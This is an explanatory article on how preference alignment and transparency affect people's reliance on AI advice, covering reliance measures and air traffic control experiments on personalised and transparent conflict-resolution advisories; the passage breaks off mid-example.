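# How preference alignment and transparency affect people's reliance on AI advice

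## What does it mean to rely on AI advice, and how is it measured?

People now make many decisions with a machine's recommendation in front of them. An air traffic controller sees a suggested turn for an aircraft, a radiologist sees a suggested diagnosis, and a driver sees a suggested route. Researchers often call the person making the decision the operator. In aviation, they often call a specific recommendation, such as "turn this aircraft 15 degrees right", an advisory. The operator can carry out the advisory, change it or reject it. This choice matters because the advice is sometimes better than the operator's own judgment and sometimes worse.

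Two properties of the system may shape that choice. Preference alignment is how closely what the system recommends, or why, matches what the individual operator would choose, or why. Transparency is how much the system shows of its aims, reasons, confidence or workings. Designers hope that operators will accept advice that resembles their own thinking and make better use of advice they can understand. To test either hope, researchers need to determine whether the advice had any effect, which is harder than counting how often people follow it.

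### Trust, acceptance and reliance

A person relies on AI advice when it changes their decision. For example, a driver might cross a town she knows well with a navigation app running. On Monday she plans to take the ring road, the app recommends it, and she takes it. Her choice agrees with the advice, and she has accepted the advice in the sense of carrying it out, but she would have taken the same route without the app. On Tuesday she plans to take the bridge, but the app recommends the tunnel and she takes that instead. She relied on the app only on Tuesday, but a log of her journeys would show that she followed its advice on both days.

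Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so whether she was right to change her mind depends on the traffic. She overrelied on the advice if the tunnel was blocked, but she would have underrelied if it was clear and she had stuck to the bridge.

Her feelings about the app are also distinct from her reliance on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, such as reliance, only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. The driver may think highly of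 her app and still not bother to type in an address for a short trip. In an unfamiliar city, she may follow an app she distrusts because she has nothing better.

Both kinds of inappropriate reliance have long occurred outside the laboratory. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

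Trust and reliance tend to go together, but only loosely. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants trusted the system and how far they followed its recommendations, which means trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. People who trusted the system less made more use of the underlying evidence, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Students interviewed in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had high trust in human experts but seldom consulted them, and used AI systems a great deal despite trusting them little. They credited the experts with more knowledge but found AI socially easier to approach. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for observing people's decisions.

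### The standard experiment

Most researchers study those decisions with the judge-advisor system, a design that psychologists developed to study advice between people. The participant makes a judgment alone, receives advice, and then makes a final judgment. The first judgment matters because it stands in for what the person would have done without the advice.

When the judgment is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

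weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

Suppose a planner expects 100 passengers, receives a forecast of 140, and revises her estimate to 120. The forecast was 40 higher than her first estimate and she moved up by 20, so the advice has a weight of 20/40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the forecast, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it fully.

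Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used this design in *Algorithm appreciation* to test whether the source of advice matters. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They then all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the correct weight. Some were told that the figure came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were accurate because the algorithm simply averaged those guesses. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to earlier participants, a difference that only the label can explain.

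Whether a weight of 0.45 is too much or too little depends on how good the advice is. When the advice comes from one randomly chosen peer, a person who wants to be accurate should usually average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Earlier research found that people typically give it 0.30 to 0.35. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had drawn on the estimates of 314 people. Participants preferred the algorithm to a single human adviser, but they gave its advice a weight of only 0.34, when it should have been close to 1.

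The measure is undefined when the advice equals the person's first judgment, because the formula then divides by zero. It therefore can't measure reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start, and preference alignment makes these cases more common. It is also of little use for choices between options, where a person can't move partway toward the advice.

### Counting changes of mind

For such choices, researchers can use the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements with the advice in which the operator switched to it. A hypothetical example shows why they should report it alongside the acceptance rate. An operator handles 100 cases with a general adviser and another 100 with an adviser tuned to her preferences, and she keeps her first choice whenever the advice matches it.

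| | General adviser | Personalised adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matches her first choice | 60 | 85 |
| She first disagrees | 40 | 15 |
| She moves to the advice | 10 | 3 |
| Acceptance | 70% | 88% |
| Switch rate | 25% | 20% |

Personalisation succeeds if measured by acceptance, which rose by 18 percentage points, but it reduced the adviser's influence on decisions. The personalised adviser changed three of the operator's decisions, while the general one changed ten. With personalisation, the operator already agreed with the advice in 25 more cases and changed her mind in seven fewer, which accounts for the 18-point gain.

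With only 15 disagreements, one more change of mind would have raised the personalised adviser's switch rate to 27% and reversed the order of the two advisers. The two rates also describe different cases, since tuning removed many of the disagreements and those that remain may be the ones where people are least willing to switch. Papers also define switching measures differently, so comparing them requires checking the denominator. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines a "switch fraction" as a share of all decisions, which would give 10% and 3% here.

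Real doctors have produced results similar to the invented example. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, reanalysed four medical studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then decided again. In one study, twelve radiologists reading knee scans ended up agreeing with the AI 71% of the time, almost the same rate as seven orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays in another (72%).

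Campagner and colleagues then computed an "influence index". They took the agreement between the doctors' final decisions and the AI, corrected for chance agreement, and subtracted the same quantity for the doctors' first decisions. The difference is the agreement that arose after the doctors saw the advice. The index was 0.27 for the X-rays and zero for the knee scans. The orthopaedists had moved to the AI's answer in 19% of cases and the radiologists in 3%. The sample of seven doctors and 12 X-ray images was small, so 0.27 is a rough estimate, but the contrast shows that a 71% agreement rate is a poor measure of how much the advice changed the doctors' decisions.

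Advice may have influenced someone even when such an index is zero. A radiologist who hears her own diagnosis repeated may become surer of it, order fewer further tests and move on faster. Campagner and colleagues try to measure part of this effect by asking for confidence before and after the advice, and they count it as beneficial when a correct doctor grows more confident after correct advice. Without those ratings, the change in confidence would go unobserved. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the general rule that an observer cannot infer reliance when the first decision already matches the advice.

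### Right advice and wrong advice

The switch rate measures how much advice influences decisions, but not whether it improves them. For example, if each of the 40 disagreements with the general adviser involves two options, one of them correct, the adviser might be right in 24 and the operator in 16. An operator who switches to the advice in 8 of the 24 and 2 of the 16 makes six more correct decisions than she would have made alone. Another who switches in 2 of the 24 and 8 of the 16 makes six fewer. Both operators accept 70% of the advice and have a switch rate of 25%.

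Two rates distinguish these operators. Relative AI reliance is how often the operator switched to the right answer when she was wrong at first and the advice was right. It was 33% for the first operator and 8% for the second. Relative self-reliance is how often she kept her answer when she was right at first and the advice was wrong. It was 88% for the first and 50% for the second. This kind of analysis shows underreliance among the knee-scan radiologists, which a summary figure for agreement does not reveal. Wrong advice hardly ever misled them, but when they started out wrong and the AI was right, they mostly kept their wrong answer.

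*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows what researchers can miss if they don't measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately. In the study, 240 participants judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, participants who could see them followed the combined advice more often. The agreement carried no information about correctness, because the experimenters had made the advice right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants followed both right and wrong advice more often, so a single reliance score would have risen, and a designer might have mistaken that for an improvement.

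*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance more formally, as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It separates this from the person's ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and measures performance against the payoff that a perfectly rational decision-maker would earn with the same information. On this account, a person who cannot tell good advice from bad does best to follow the AI every time if it is right more often than she is, a point that the word "overreliance" tends to obscure. She will follow the AI whenever it is wrong, but she will still make better decisions than she would alone. To do better still, she needs some way of spotting the errors, because general scepticism will not help her.

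Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 experiments judged reliance by the final decision alone, 10 used the pair of rates above or close relatives, and two used a scheme that labels each of the eight combinations of first decision, advice and final decision as beneficial or detrimental. The choice of measure can change the result. If a person and an AI both start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the case counts as overreliance under the final-decision approach, but the paired rates exclude it because the advice changed nothing. Twenty of the 22 experiments asked for a judgment before showing the advice, so most of the data needed to measure influence now exists.

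That habit makes studies less realistic, since many working systems show their advice alongside the problem. Kokje et al. (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compared the two arrangements and concluded that the better one depends on the context and the use. A second review, *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice* (2026), criticizes the field more broadly for neglecting realistic decisions. The method is even harder to apply to chatbots, because people don't simply accept or reject a long answer. Conversation logs are realistic but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they record what users say next and reveal little about their beliefs and later decisions.

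Raees and Papangelis report two limits that matter for air traffic control. In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were novices, and most of the measures assume a task with one correct answer. Controllers are experts who often have several safe solutions to choose from. If two turns would both keep a pair of aircraft apart, rejecting the one the machine suggests is neither an error nor a success on any of these measures.

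### No fixed attitude to machine advice

The evidence does not show that people are generally suspicious of machine advice or generally too fond of it, so researchers cannot treat this attitude as a constant when they look for the effect of alignment or transparency.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) presents evidence that people distrust algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In its first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do. Beforehand, they saw either 15 predictions by a statistical model with the true results, the results of their own predictions, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. The model was more accurate but made visible mistakes, and people who had seen its predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had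 seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who excuses her own bad choice of route but loses faith in a satellite navigation system that makes the same mistake.

Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, which they named algorithm appreciation, in people who had seen no track record. This fits the results of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also preferred the model or were indifferent when they saw no performance data. When Logg and colleagues offered a similar choice, 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. By contrast, the experts they tested, 70 national security professionals, gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or a person, which made their forecasts less accurate than those of lay people who took the algorithm's advice.

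Reliance also depends on the difficulty of the task. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked 1,500 people in three experiments to count the heads in photographs of crowds. Participants relied more on algorithmic advice than on the average guess of 5,000 people, and the difference grew when the crowd was harder to count. Bad advice also reduced their reliance on the algorithm more, lowering the weight they gave its advice by about 0.14, compared with 0.11 for the crowd's. Reliance on machine advice thus depends on what people have seen the machine do, how hard the task is and how much they think they already know. An experiment on alignment or transparency has to hold these factors constant, or at least measure them.

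### What a system can match and what it can show

Alignment and transparency each cover several things that an experimenter can vary separately. For example, when two aircraft are on converging paths, a controller might prefer to turn the first one right, to pass behind the second. An advisory to make the same turn matches her choice, but not necessarily her reasons. She may want to leave room for a third aircraft, while the software minimises extra distance. Her style is the pattern across many such conflicts, such as a habit of solving them with turns rather than speed changes. A system could share that style and still differ from her on a particular conflict. The air traffic control experiments focus on choice and style. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates choice from reasons by letting people select among AI advisers whose decisions and value-based reasoning match their own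 in different ways.

Transparency also takes several forms. The system can show its aims, such as the shortest detour or the widest separation, or describe its general method, which stays the same from case to case. It can also give its reason for a particular advisory, which is what most researchers mean by an explanation, or its confidence in that advisory. Only information that varies with the case can help the operator decide which advisories to reject, while a description of aims or method can at most help her judge how far to rely on the system overall, or in which kinds of situation.

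The two properties also interact. Matching the operator's choices reduces the number of disagreements, and transparency can help resolve those that remain. But transparency can also create new disagreements. The controller who sees her own preferred turn on the screen has no reason to object until the display shows that the software chose it to save fuel and did not account for the third aircraft.

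## Do operators accept advice more often when it matches their own way of solving the problem?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart. Between airports, this is usually at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. If two aircraft's paths would bring them closer than that, they are in conflict, and a controller resolves it by telling one or both pilots to change heading, speed or height.

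Most air traffic conflicts have several safe solutions. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, gives the example of two aircraft flying at the same speed and height toward a point where their paths cross at a right angle. The controller can turn either aircraft behind the other, turn one in front of the other, or turn both slightly. Many controllers like to turn one behind the other because this takes a single instruction and little monitoring. Turning both is also common and shares the detour between them. Software that looks for the best solution could arrive at any of these, depending on how its designers weigh fuel, distance and other factors. A controller may therefore reject a safe advisory because she would have solved the conflict differently.

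Westin suggests that such mismatches help explain why controllers have rejected several earlier tools. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, tried to avoid the problem with its Controller Resolution Assistant, which offered a ranked list of solutions based on strategies that controllers use. Controllers who tried it reacted favourably overall, but they spent a lot of time searching the list for a solution they preferred. Preferences also varied by workplace. Controllers in Lisbon preferred to turn aircraft, while those in Malmö preferred to change the aircraft's altitude.

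### Strategic conformance

Westin and his colleagues Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn proposed matching the advice to the individual. They call this strategic conformance, the degree to which a system's problem-solving style matches the individual operator's. Style includes both the solution and the reasoning behind it. Operators can't observe the software's reasoning, so they have to infer it from the solutions. If the software turns the slower aircraft behind the faster one, a controller who would have done the same may assume that the software also took the difference in speed into account.

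MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation) was a project within SESAR, Europe's programme for modernising air traffic management. Its researchers wanted to know whether air traffic controllers would accept advice from software that solved conflicts between aircraft exactly as they did, or reject it simply because it came from a machine. No such software existed, and earlier attempts to model controllers' strategies could not guarantee a match with any one person. The researchers therefore recorded controllers' solutions and later showed them to the same controllers as machine advice. They took inspiration from an earlier experiment in which operators watched disguised replays of their own work and tended to blame the supposed machine for their own mistakes.

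### The Solution Space Diagram

Controllers in the experiment solved conflicts using the Solution Space Diagram, a display under development at Delft University of Technology. It shows which headings and speeds would bring a selected aircraft too close to another, and the controller chooses from the rest.

Suppose the controller selects aircraft A, and aircraft B is nearby. The software draws a circle around B that A must not enter, with a radius of five nautical miles. It then draws two lines from A that just touch the sides of the circle, forming a wedge. If A's velocity relative to B (A's velocity minus B's) points into the wedge, A will eventually enter the circle. Adding B's velocity to every point in the wedge gives the actual headings and speeds that A has to avoid.

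The full version of the display shows this forbidden area as part of a triangle, inside a ring whose inner and outer edges mark A's lowest and highest speeds. The first experiment used a simpler version, the heading band, which shows only the headings to avoid at A's current speed. Stretches of the band turned red if a conflict would occur within two minutes and yellow if in two to five minutes. To turn the aircraft, controllers dragged a line to a clear part of the band and pressed a key. They could also change the speed with the mouse wheel and watch the coloured stretches move.

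### The replay experiment

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part, with an average of only two and a half years of experience. Twelve handled traffic between airports, three were finishing their training for that work, and one worked in a tower.

In the first week, the controllers handled traffic without advice. Each session lasted two minutes, with the simulator running at four times normal speed. Controllers had to direct aircraft to their exit points and prevent conflicts, including one that the researchers had built into the traffic. Every controller met each of the four built-in conflicts four times. The researchers rotated the map and renamed the points on it so controllers would not notice the repetition. They also kept all aircraft at the same height, so controllers could change only heading and speed.

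The researchers spent the next two weeks turning these solutions into advisories. They described each solution by three features: which aircraft the controller had moved, whether she had changed its heading, its speed or both, and in which direction. An advisory was conformal if it matched the controller's own solution on all three, regardless of the exact size of a turn. For a nonconformal advisory, they used the solution of a colleague who had resolved the same conflict differently on at least one feature. If a controller had turned aircraft B to the right, for example, her nonconformal advisory might turn B to the left or slow down aircraft A.

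In the final week, the controllers handled the same traffic again with what they believed was an automated adviser. When an advisory appeared, the software beeped, selected one of the two aircraft and drew the proposed solution on that aircraft's heading band. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject the advisory, and could solve the conflict her own way if she rejected it. The researchers told controllers that every advisory would resolve the conflict, though not always in the best way. Each controller received 32 advisories, half of them conformal. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised any of their own solutions.

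For half of the advisories, the software would carry out the solution if the controller did nothing for 15 seconds, and for the other half it needed her consent. Controllers seldom let the time run out, so there was no detectable difference between the two conditions and the researchers combined them.

### More acceptance and faster answers

Controllers accepted 337 of the 512 advisories, or 65.8%. They were more likely to accept their own solutions than a colleague's, and they responded to their own about a second faster.

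| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 256 | 256 |
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The difference in acceptance is 18 percentage points, or about a third in relative terms, and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). Controllers also rated their agreement with conformal advisories higher. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013), an early report of the experiment, describes the same pattern in acceptance, agreement and response time.

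The 56.6% acceptance rate shows the advice's influence better than the 75% rate, because controllers who accepted matching advice may have been about to repeat their own solutions anyway. If controllers still preferred their earlier solutions, they gave them up more than half the time when the software proposed something else. The experiment cannot confirm that they still preferred them, because the advisories appeared before controllers had acted and nobody asked them for a first choice.

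Busy traffic raised acceptance almost as much as a match did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in the sessions with more aircraft and 57.0% in the quieter ones, and they tended to answer slightly faster when busy (5.1 seconds against 5.7). Westin suggests that time pressure led them to evaluate the advice less fully. They may have answered conformal advisories faster for a similar reason, or simply because they recognised a familiar solution sooner. Since every advisory in the experiment was safe, the results can't show whether controllers checked less when they answered faster.

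Part of the effect may also come from the quality of the solutions. In all four conflicts, the positions and speeds of the aircraft favoured some solutions over others. In one conflict, 13 of the 16 controllers consistently sent the same aircraft in front of the other. A nonconformal advisory for these controllers had to differ from their usual solution, so it was more likely to be unusual, and perhaps worse. Controllers might have rejected it even if they had no personal style. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same advisory to controllers with different habits and testing whether those whose habits it matches accept it more often.

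### Why did controllers reject their own solutions?

Controllers rejected about a quarter (64 of 256) of the advisories that repeated their own solutions. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, lists 61 rejections, which is also about a quarter.

Participants who rejected their own solutions in the first experiment may have distrusted the machine, disliked taking advice from anyone, misunderstood what the display was proposing, or changed their minds about how to solve the conflict. Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined these possibilities with 14 Swedish participants in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They again recorded participants' solutions and returned them as advice, but used a single conflict in which two aircraft met at a right angle and neither was easier to move than the other. They also based the matching advice on each participant's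 most persistent pattern over four attempts, whereas the first experiment had mostly relied on individual solutions.

To test for distrust of automation, the researchers told five experienced air traffic controllers that some advisories came from software and others from another controller. A label on the screen repeated the supposed source. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, and the one they rejected was a conformal advisory labeled as automation. With so few people and almost no rejections, the experiment could not show whether acceptance depended on the source or on the match with the controller's own solution. Two of the five said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with, and one participant said there had been no reason to distrust the suggestions.

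In a questionnaire, the controllers on average rated the human adviser's solutions as slightly more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels. The difference came from only three of the five controllers, but it raises the possibility that perceived similarity depends partly on who seems to be giving the advice. Matching an operator's solutions might then help less than a designer expects if the operator assumes that a machine does not think as she does.

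In the display experiment, nine trainees used both the heading band and the full triangular version of the Solution Space Diagram. They accepted 14 of 18 conformal advisories (77.8%) and 12 of 18 nonconformal ones (66.7%). The difference was in the same direction as in the first experiment, but it was only two advisories. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, report that the effect of conformance was not statistically significant. With such a small sample, the result is compatible with no effect and with one as large as the Irish controllers showed. Trainees may also have less settled habits than working controllers, which would make their solutions harder to match.

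The display made no difference to acceptance either, and trainees accepted 13 of 18 advisories with each version. They preferred the triangles, which they felt helped them understand why the system suggested a particular solution, but they also found them more cluttered. Both versions showed which headings or speeds were unsafe, and the triangles showed this for all speeds at once, but neither gave the reason for an advisory. The experiment therefore tested whether fuller information about the traffic affects acceptance, but not whether explaining the software's choice does.

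The triangles also made it harder to match advice to each trainee's own solutions. The researchers had recorded those solutions with the heading band, but trainees tended to use speed changes more often with the triangles, presumably because the display made them easier to see. A turn that matched a trainee's habits with the heading band may therefore have looked like a poor choice with the triangles, where she could see that a speed change would also work. An operator's preferred solution thus depends partly on her tools, so a new display could make a personalised adviser out of date.

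### How consistent are controllers?

A system can match its advice to an operator's style only if the operator solves similar problems in similar ways. Operators' styles also have to differ from one another, since otherwise one system would suit everyone.

Westin checked whether controllers solved the same conflict consistently by analysing the solutions that participants in all three experiments had produced without advice. The Irish controllers had produced 255 of these solutions and the Swedish participants 56. Each participant had faced every conflict four times without being told that it was repeated. Westin counted a controller as consistent on a conflict if they solved it the same way at least three times.

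Whether two solutions are the same depends on how we describe them. Suppose a controller turns aircraft A behind B on one occasion and B behind A on another. She uses the same manoeuvre both times, but B passes ahead in the first case and A in the second. If she instead turns A behind B and later turns B in front of A, the manoeuvres differ but B passes ahead both times. Westin analysed the manoeuvre, the final arrangement of the aircraft, and whether the controller moved one aircraft or both. He then looked at finer details, such as the type of change and its direction.

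The table shows how many of the 16 Irish controllers were consistent on each of the broad descriptions.

| | Conflict 1 | Conflict 2 | Conflict 3 | Conflict 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft passed ahead | 15 | 7 | 13 | 16 |
| Whether the aircraft they moved first went in front or behind | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Whether they moved one aircraft or both | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 |

Controllers were less consistent when their solutions were compared in more detail. In the second conflict, ten controllers were consistent in how many aircraft they moved, but only one was also consistent in which aircraft to move, the type of change and its direction. Westin concludes that controllers are stable in their broad strategy but not in the details, and that they disagree with one another about how to solve conflicts.

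The Irish results are weaker evidence for stable personal strategies than this conclusion suggests. Each row of the table describes a choice between two options. A controller who tossed a coin every time would have a 62.5% chance of making the same choice at least three times out of four, so about ten of the 16 would count as consistent by luck. Only the 15 and 16 in the top row are well above that. In those two conflicts, all the consistent controllers sent the same aircraft ahead, which was also the arrangement that the geometry favoured, so a personalised system would have had little to personalise in that choice.

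The Swedish experiments offer a better test because their conflict did not favour either aircraft. Seven participants consistently sent the aircraft they moved behind the other, four consistently sent it in front, and three did each twice. Ten of the 14 solved the conflict the same way all four times on at least one of the descriptions of a solution that Westin and colleagues tried. Coin tosses would produce four identical choices only one time in eight, but trying several descriptions makes it easier to find one that fits. Participants who rated themselves as more consistent also tended to choose more consistently between passing in front and passing behind. Some controllers therefore probably have a personal style, but four attempts at one conflict are too few to establish how many do.

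This variability could explain many of the rejected replays. The first experiment defined a match by the aircraft, the type of change and its direction, which controllers often varied from one attempt to the next. An advisory that repeated a controller's solution from two weeks earlier may not have matched what she now wanted. Practice with the simulator may also have taught her a better solution. Some of the colleagues' solutions, meanwhile, may have matched her current preference. These errors make the two groups of advisories more alike, so a more accurate match could raise acceptance by more than 18 points.

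The response times fit this account. Controllers took longer to reject nonconformal advisories than to reject replays of their own solutions, although Westin had expected them to reject nonconformal advisories quickly because the mismatch should have been obvious. He suggests that some of the rejected replays matched the controller's style even less than the typical nonconformal advisory did, so controllers could reject them sooner. Inconsistency is the best supported explanation for the rejections, but it remains an inference, and confirming it would require asking controllers for their preferred solution just before each advisory appeared.

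### What a match can hide

Replays let the researchers study personalised advice without building a system to generate it, but they work only for conflicts that the controller has already solved. A later experiment avoided this limit by using advice from a machine-learning model. A practical system would also have to decide which parts of a controller's style to copy. The consistency results suggest starting with broad preferences, such as passing behind, before copying specific turns.

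Even a system that could do this might not suit every workplace. Controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic over to each other, so each needs to understand what the other is doing and why. Partly for this reason, training makes their methods more alike, and software that adapted to each person's habits could counteract that training.

Another objection is that advice copied from the operator adds nothing to what she already knows. Westin answers that a match may be most useful when a tool is new. Controllers are unlikely to trust a system before they have used it and may not use it until they trust it, so familiar advice could help them start. Westin and colleagues suggest that the system could then match the operator less as trust develops, gradually introducing solutions better than her own. This depends on people continuing to accept the advice once it stops resembling their own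 choices. None of the experiments tested that, because each controller's sessions with the adviser took place within a single week.

Westin also warns that conformance can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how well the system performs. An operator may become more confident in her solution when the software suggests it too, but software that has copied her habits will also have copied her mistakes, so its agreement is not independent evidence that she is right. The replay experiments showed that controllers accept more advice when it resembles their own solutions, but they could not test whether controllers would notice if that advice were wrong, because the researchers made sure that every advisory was safe.

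## Can showing controllers more about an AI's aims make them accept its advice less?

When software proposes a turn, a controller can see where the aircraft would go, but she can't always tell the software's target distance between it and other traffic. The target might be six nautical miles, just above the usual minimum of five, or it might be ten. Displaying this target tells her something about the software's aims, and researchers hoped this would make advice easier to accept, particularly when it differed from what the controller would have done.

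The MAHALO project (Modern ATM [air traffic management] via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation) tested this idea together with preference alignment. It followed the replay experiments and involved some of the same researchers. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes conformal advice, which matches the controller's preferences, and transparent advice as contrasting ways to help a controller make sense of what the software suggests. It names the four possible combinations, calling software that was both conformal and transparent "perfect AI" and software that did the right thing for reasons the controller couldn't see "confusing AI". After the experiment, the researchers concluded that "confusing AI" had worked best.

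### Three advisers and three displays

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports the project's main experiment, which involved 34 working controllers in Italy and Sweden. The researchers excluded two because of errors in their data, which left 18 Italians with an average of 21 years' experience and 14 Swedes with an average of 16.5.

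Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice. These were six traffic situations, each repeated six times, in which two aircraft at the same altitude were on course to collide. The controllers in Sweden returned four weeks later, and those in Italy six weeks later, to supervise software that handled routine traffic and issued an advisory for each conflict.

The advisories came from three sources. Personal advice followed patterns in the controller's own earlier solutions, and group advice came from a machine-learning model trained on the solutions of many controllers. Optimised advice came from a program that had learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, and it did not take the controllers' habits into account.

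The display also had three versions. The simplest showed only a line for the advised heading. The second added the Solution Space Diagram, which marks headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The third added a text explanation that included the intended separation, the distance between the two aircraft at their closest point. Controllers could estimate this distance roughly from the diagram alone.

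The researchers reused two of the earlier conflicts. In conflict A the aircraft's paths crossed at 68 degrees, and in conflict B at 134 degrees, which is closer to head-on. Every controller faced both conflicts with all nine combinations of adviser and display, for 18 runs each. Controllers could carry out the advisory as given, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advisory and move the other aircraft.

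The simulator then paused while the controller rated how much she agreed with the advice, how closely it resembled her own solution and how well she understood it. The researchers also recorded her response time, her workload and the difference between the separation she achieved and the advice's target.

### Was personal advice the most acceptable?

The results depended on the country and the conflict. Westin and colleagues analysed the two sites separately because the advice and the simulator's options differed between them.

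| | Separation intended by the optimised advice | How controllers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | 6.6 miles | Mostly accepted optimised advice as given, and nudged personal and group advice |
| Italy, conflict B | 7.7 miles | No significant differences in acceptance |
| Sweden, conflict A | 10.7 miles | Mostly accepted personal advice as given, often nudged optimised advice, and nudged or reversed group advice |
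| Sweden, conflict B | 10.5 miles | Mostly accepted personal and group advice as given, and often nudged or reversed optimised advice |

The first row contradicts the hypothesis that controllers prefer advice tailored to them. In that conflict, the Italian controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal advice (p = 0.028), and they altered it less. They changed the intended separation by an average of 0.54 miles for optimised advice, 1.62 for personal advice and 1.52 for group advice.

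But these controllers also rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solutions than the personal advice was. They may therefore have preferred advice that resembled their own thinking, as the replay experiments would suggest, and the personal advice may have failed to resemble it. The ratings can't prove this, because controllers gave them just after responding to the advice and may have rated solutions they liked as more similar to their own.

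The personal advice reflected habits that many controllers didn't clearly have. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model for each person, so they based the advice on consistent patterns in each controller's six solutions per conflict. A few controllers had solved a conflict the same way every time, but most had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, or how much separation they left.

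The optimised advice also differed greatly between the two countries, because the researchers had given the program different options. In Italy it appeared 20 seconds into the run and proposed a turn of about 15 degrees, which left a smaller separation than most of the personal advice did. In Sweden it appeared after more than a minute and a half and left a much wider separation. The Swedes' less favourable response may therefore reflect the timing of the advice or the size of the detour, so it is weak evidence about whether Italian and Swedish controllers think differently.

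The Swedish results fit the alignment hypothesis better. In conflict A, controllers changed the intended separation by an average of 0.70 miles for personal advice, 1.45 for group advice and 2.02 for optimised advice, although no two of these averages differed significantly. They also responded faster to personal advice than to group advice (p = 0.003). In conflict B, they agreed more with both personal and group advice than with optimised advice (p < 0.001 for each). However, in conflict A they agreed more with optimised advice than with group advice, even though the group model, unlike the optimised one, had learned from controllers.

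### Did the display change acceptance?

Transparency had no significant main effect. Westin and colleagues had predicted that controllers would respond better to advice when the display showed more about it, but they report a nonsignificant trend in the opposite direction. For acceptance, the published test compared all nine combinations of adviser and display at once, so it could show that the combinations differed but not how much of the difference was due to the display.

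In one case, the Italian conflict B, the display's effect depended on the type of advice. Fuller displays raised agreement with group advice but lowered it for personal and optimised advice (p = 0.011). This kind of interaction could be tested on four measures, in two conflicts at each of two sites, making 16 possible tests. If the display had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about one in six.

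The pattern also doesn't easily fit a simple account of transparency and alignment. If the personal advice had really matched what controllers wanted, showing more about it should have confirmed the match and raised agreement. Agreement fell instead, perhaps because the personal advice was poor. Westin and colleagues note that the group advice was closer to the average controller's solutions, which could explain why it fared better, but they didn't test this.

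### How information could reveal a mismatch

Westin and colleagues suggest that a fuller display helps a controller compare the intended separation with the one she prefers. She then has more reason to accept the advice if the two are close, and is more likely to notice the difference and change the advice if they are far apart. On this account, the effect of transparency on acceptance depends on how well the advice matches the controller's own preference.

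They didn't put numbers on this explanation, but an invented example shows how it could work. Suppose a controller accepts an advisory if its intended separation seems to be within 1.5 miles of the one she prefers, in either direction. She can't judge the gap perfectly, so what she perceives is the true gap plus a random error that follows a normal distribution. With only the heading line, the error has a standard deviation of 2 miles. With the full display, this falls to 0.5 miles, because the text states the intended separation. The probability that she accepts is then:

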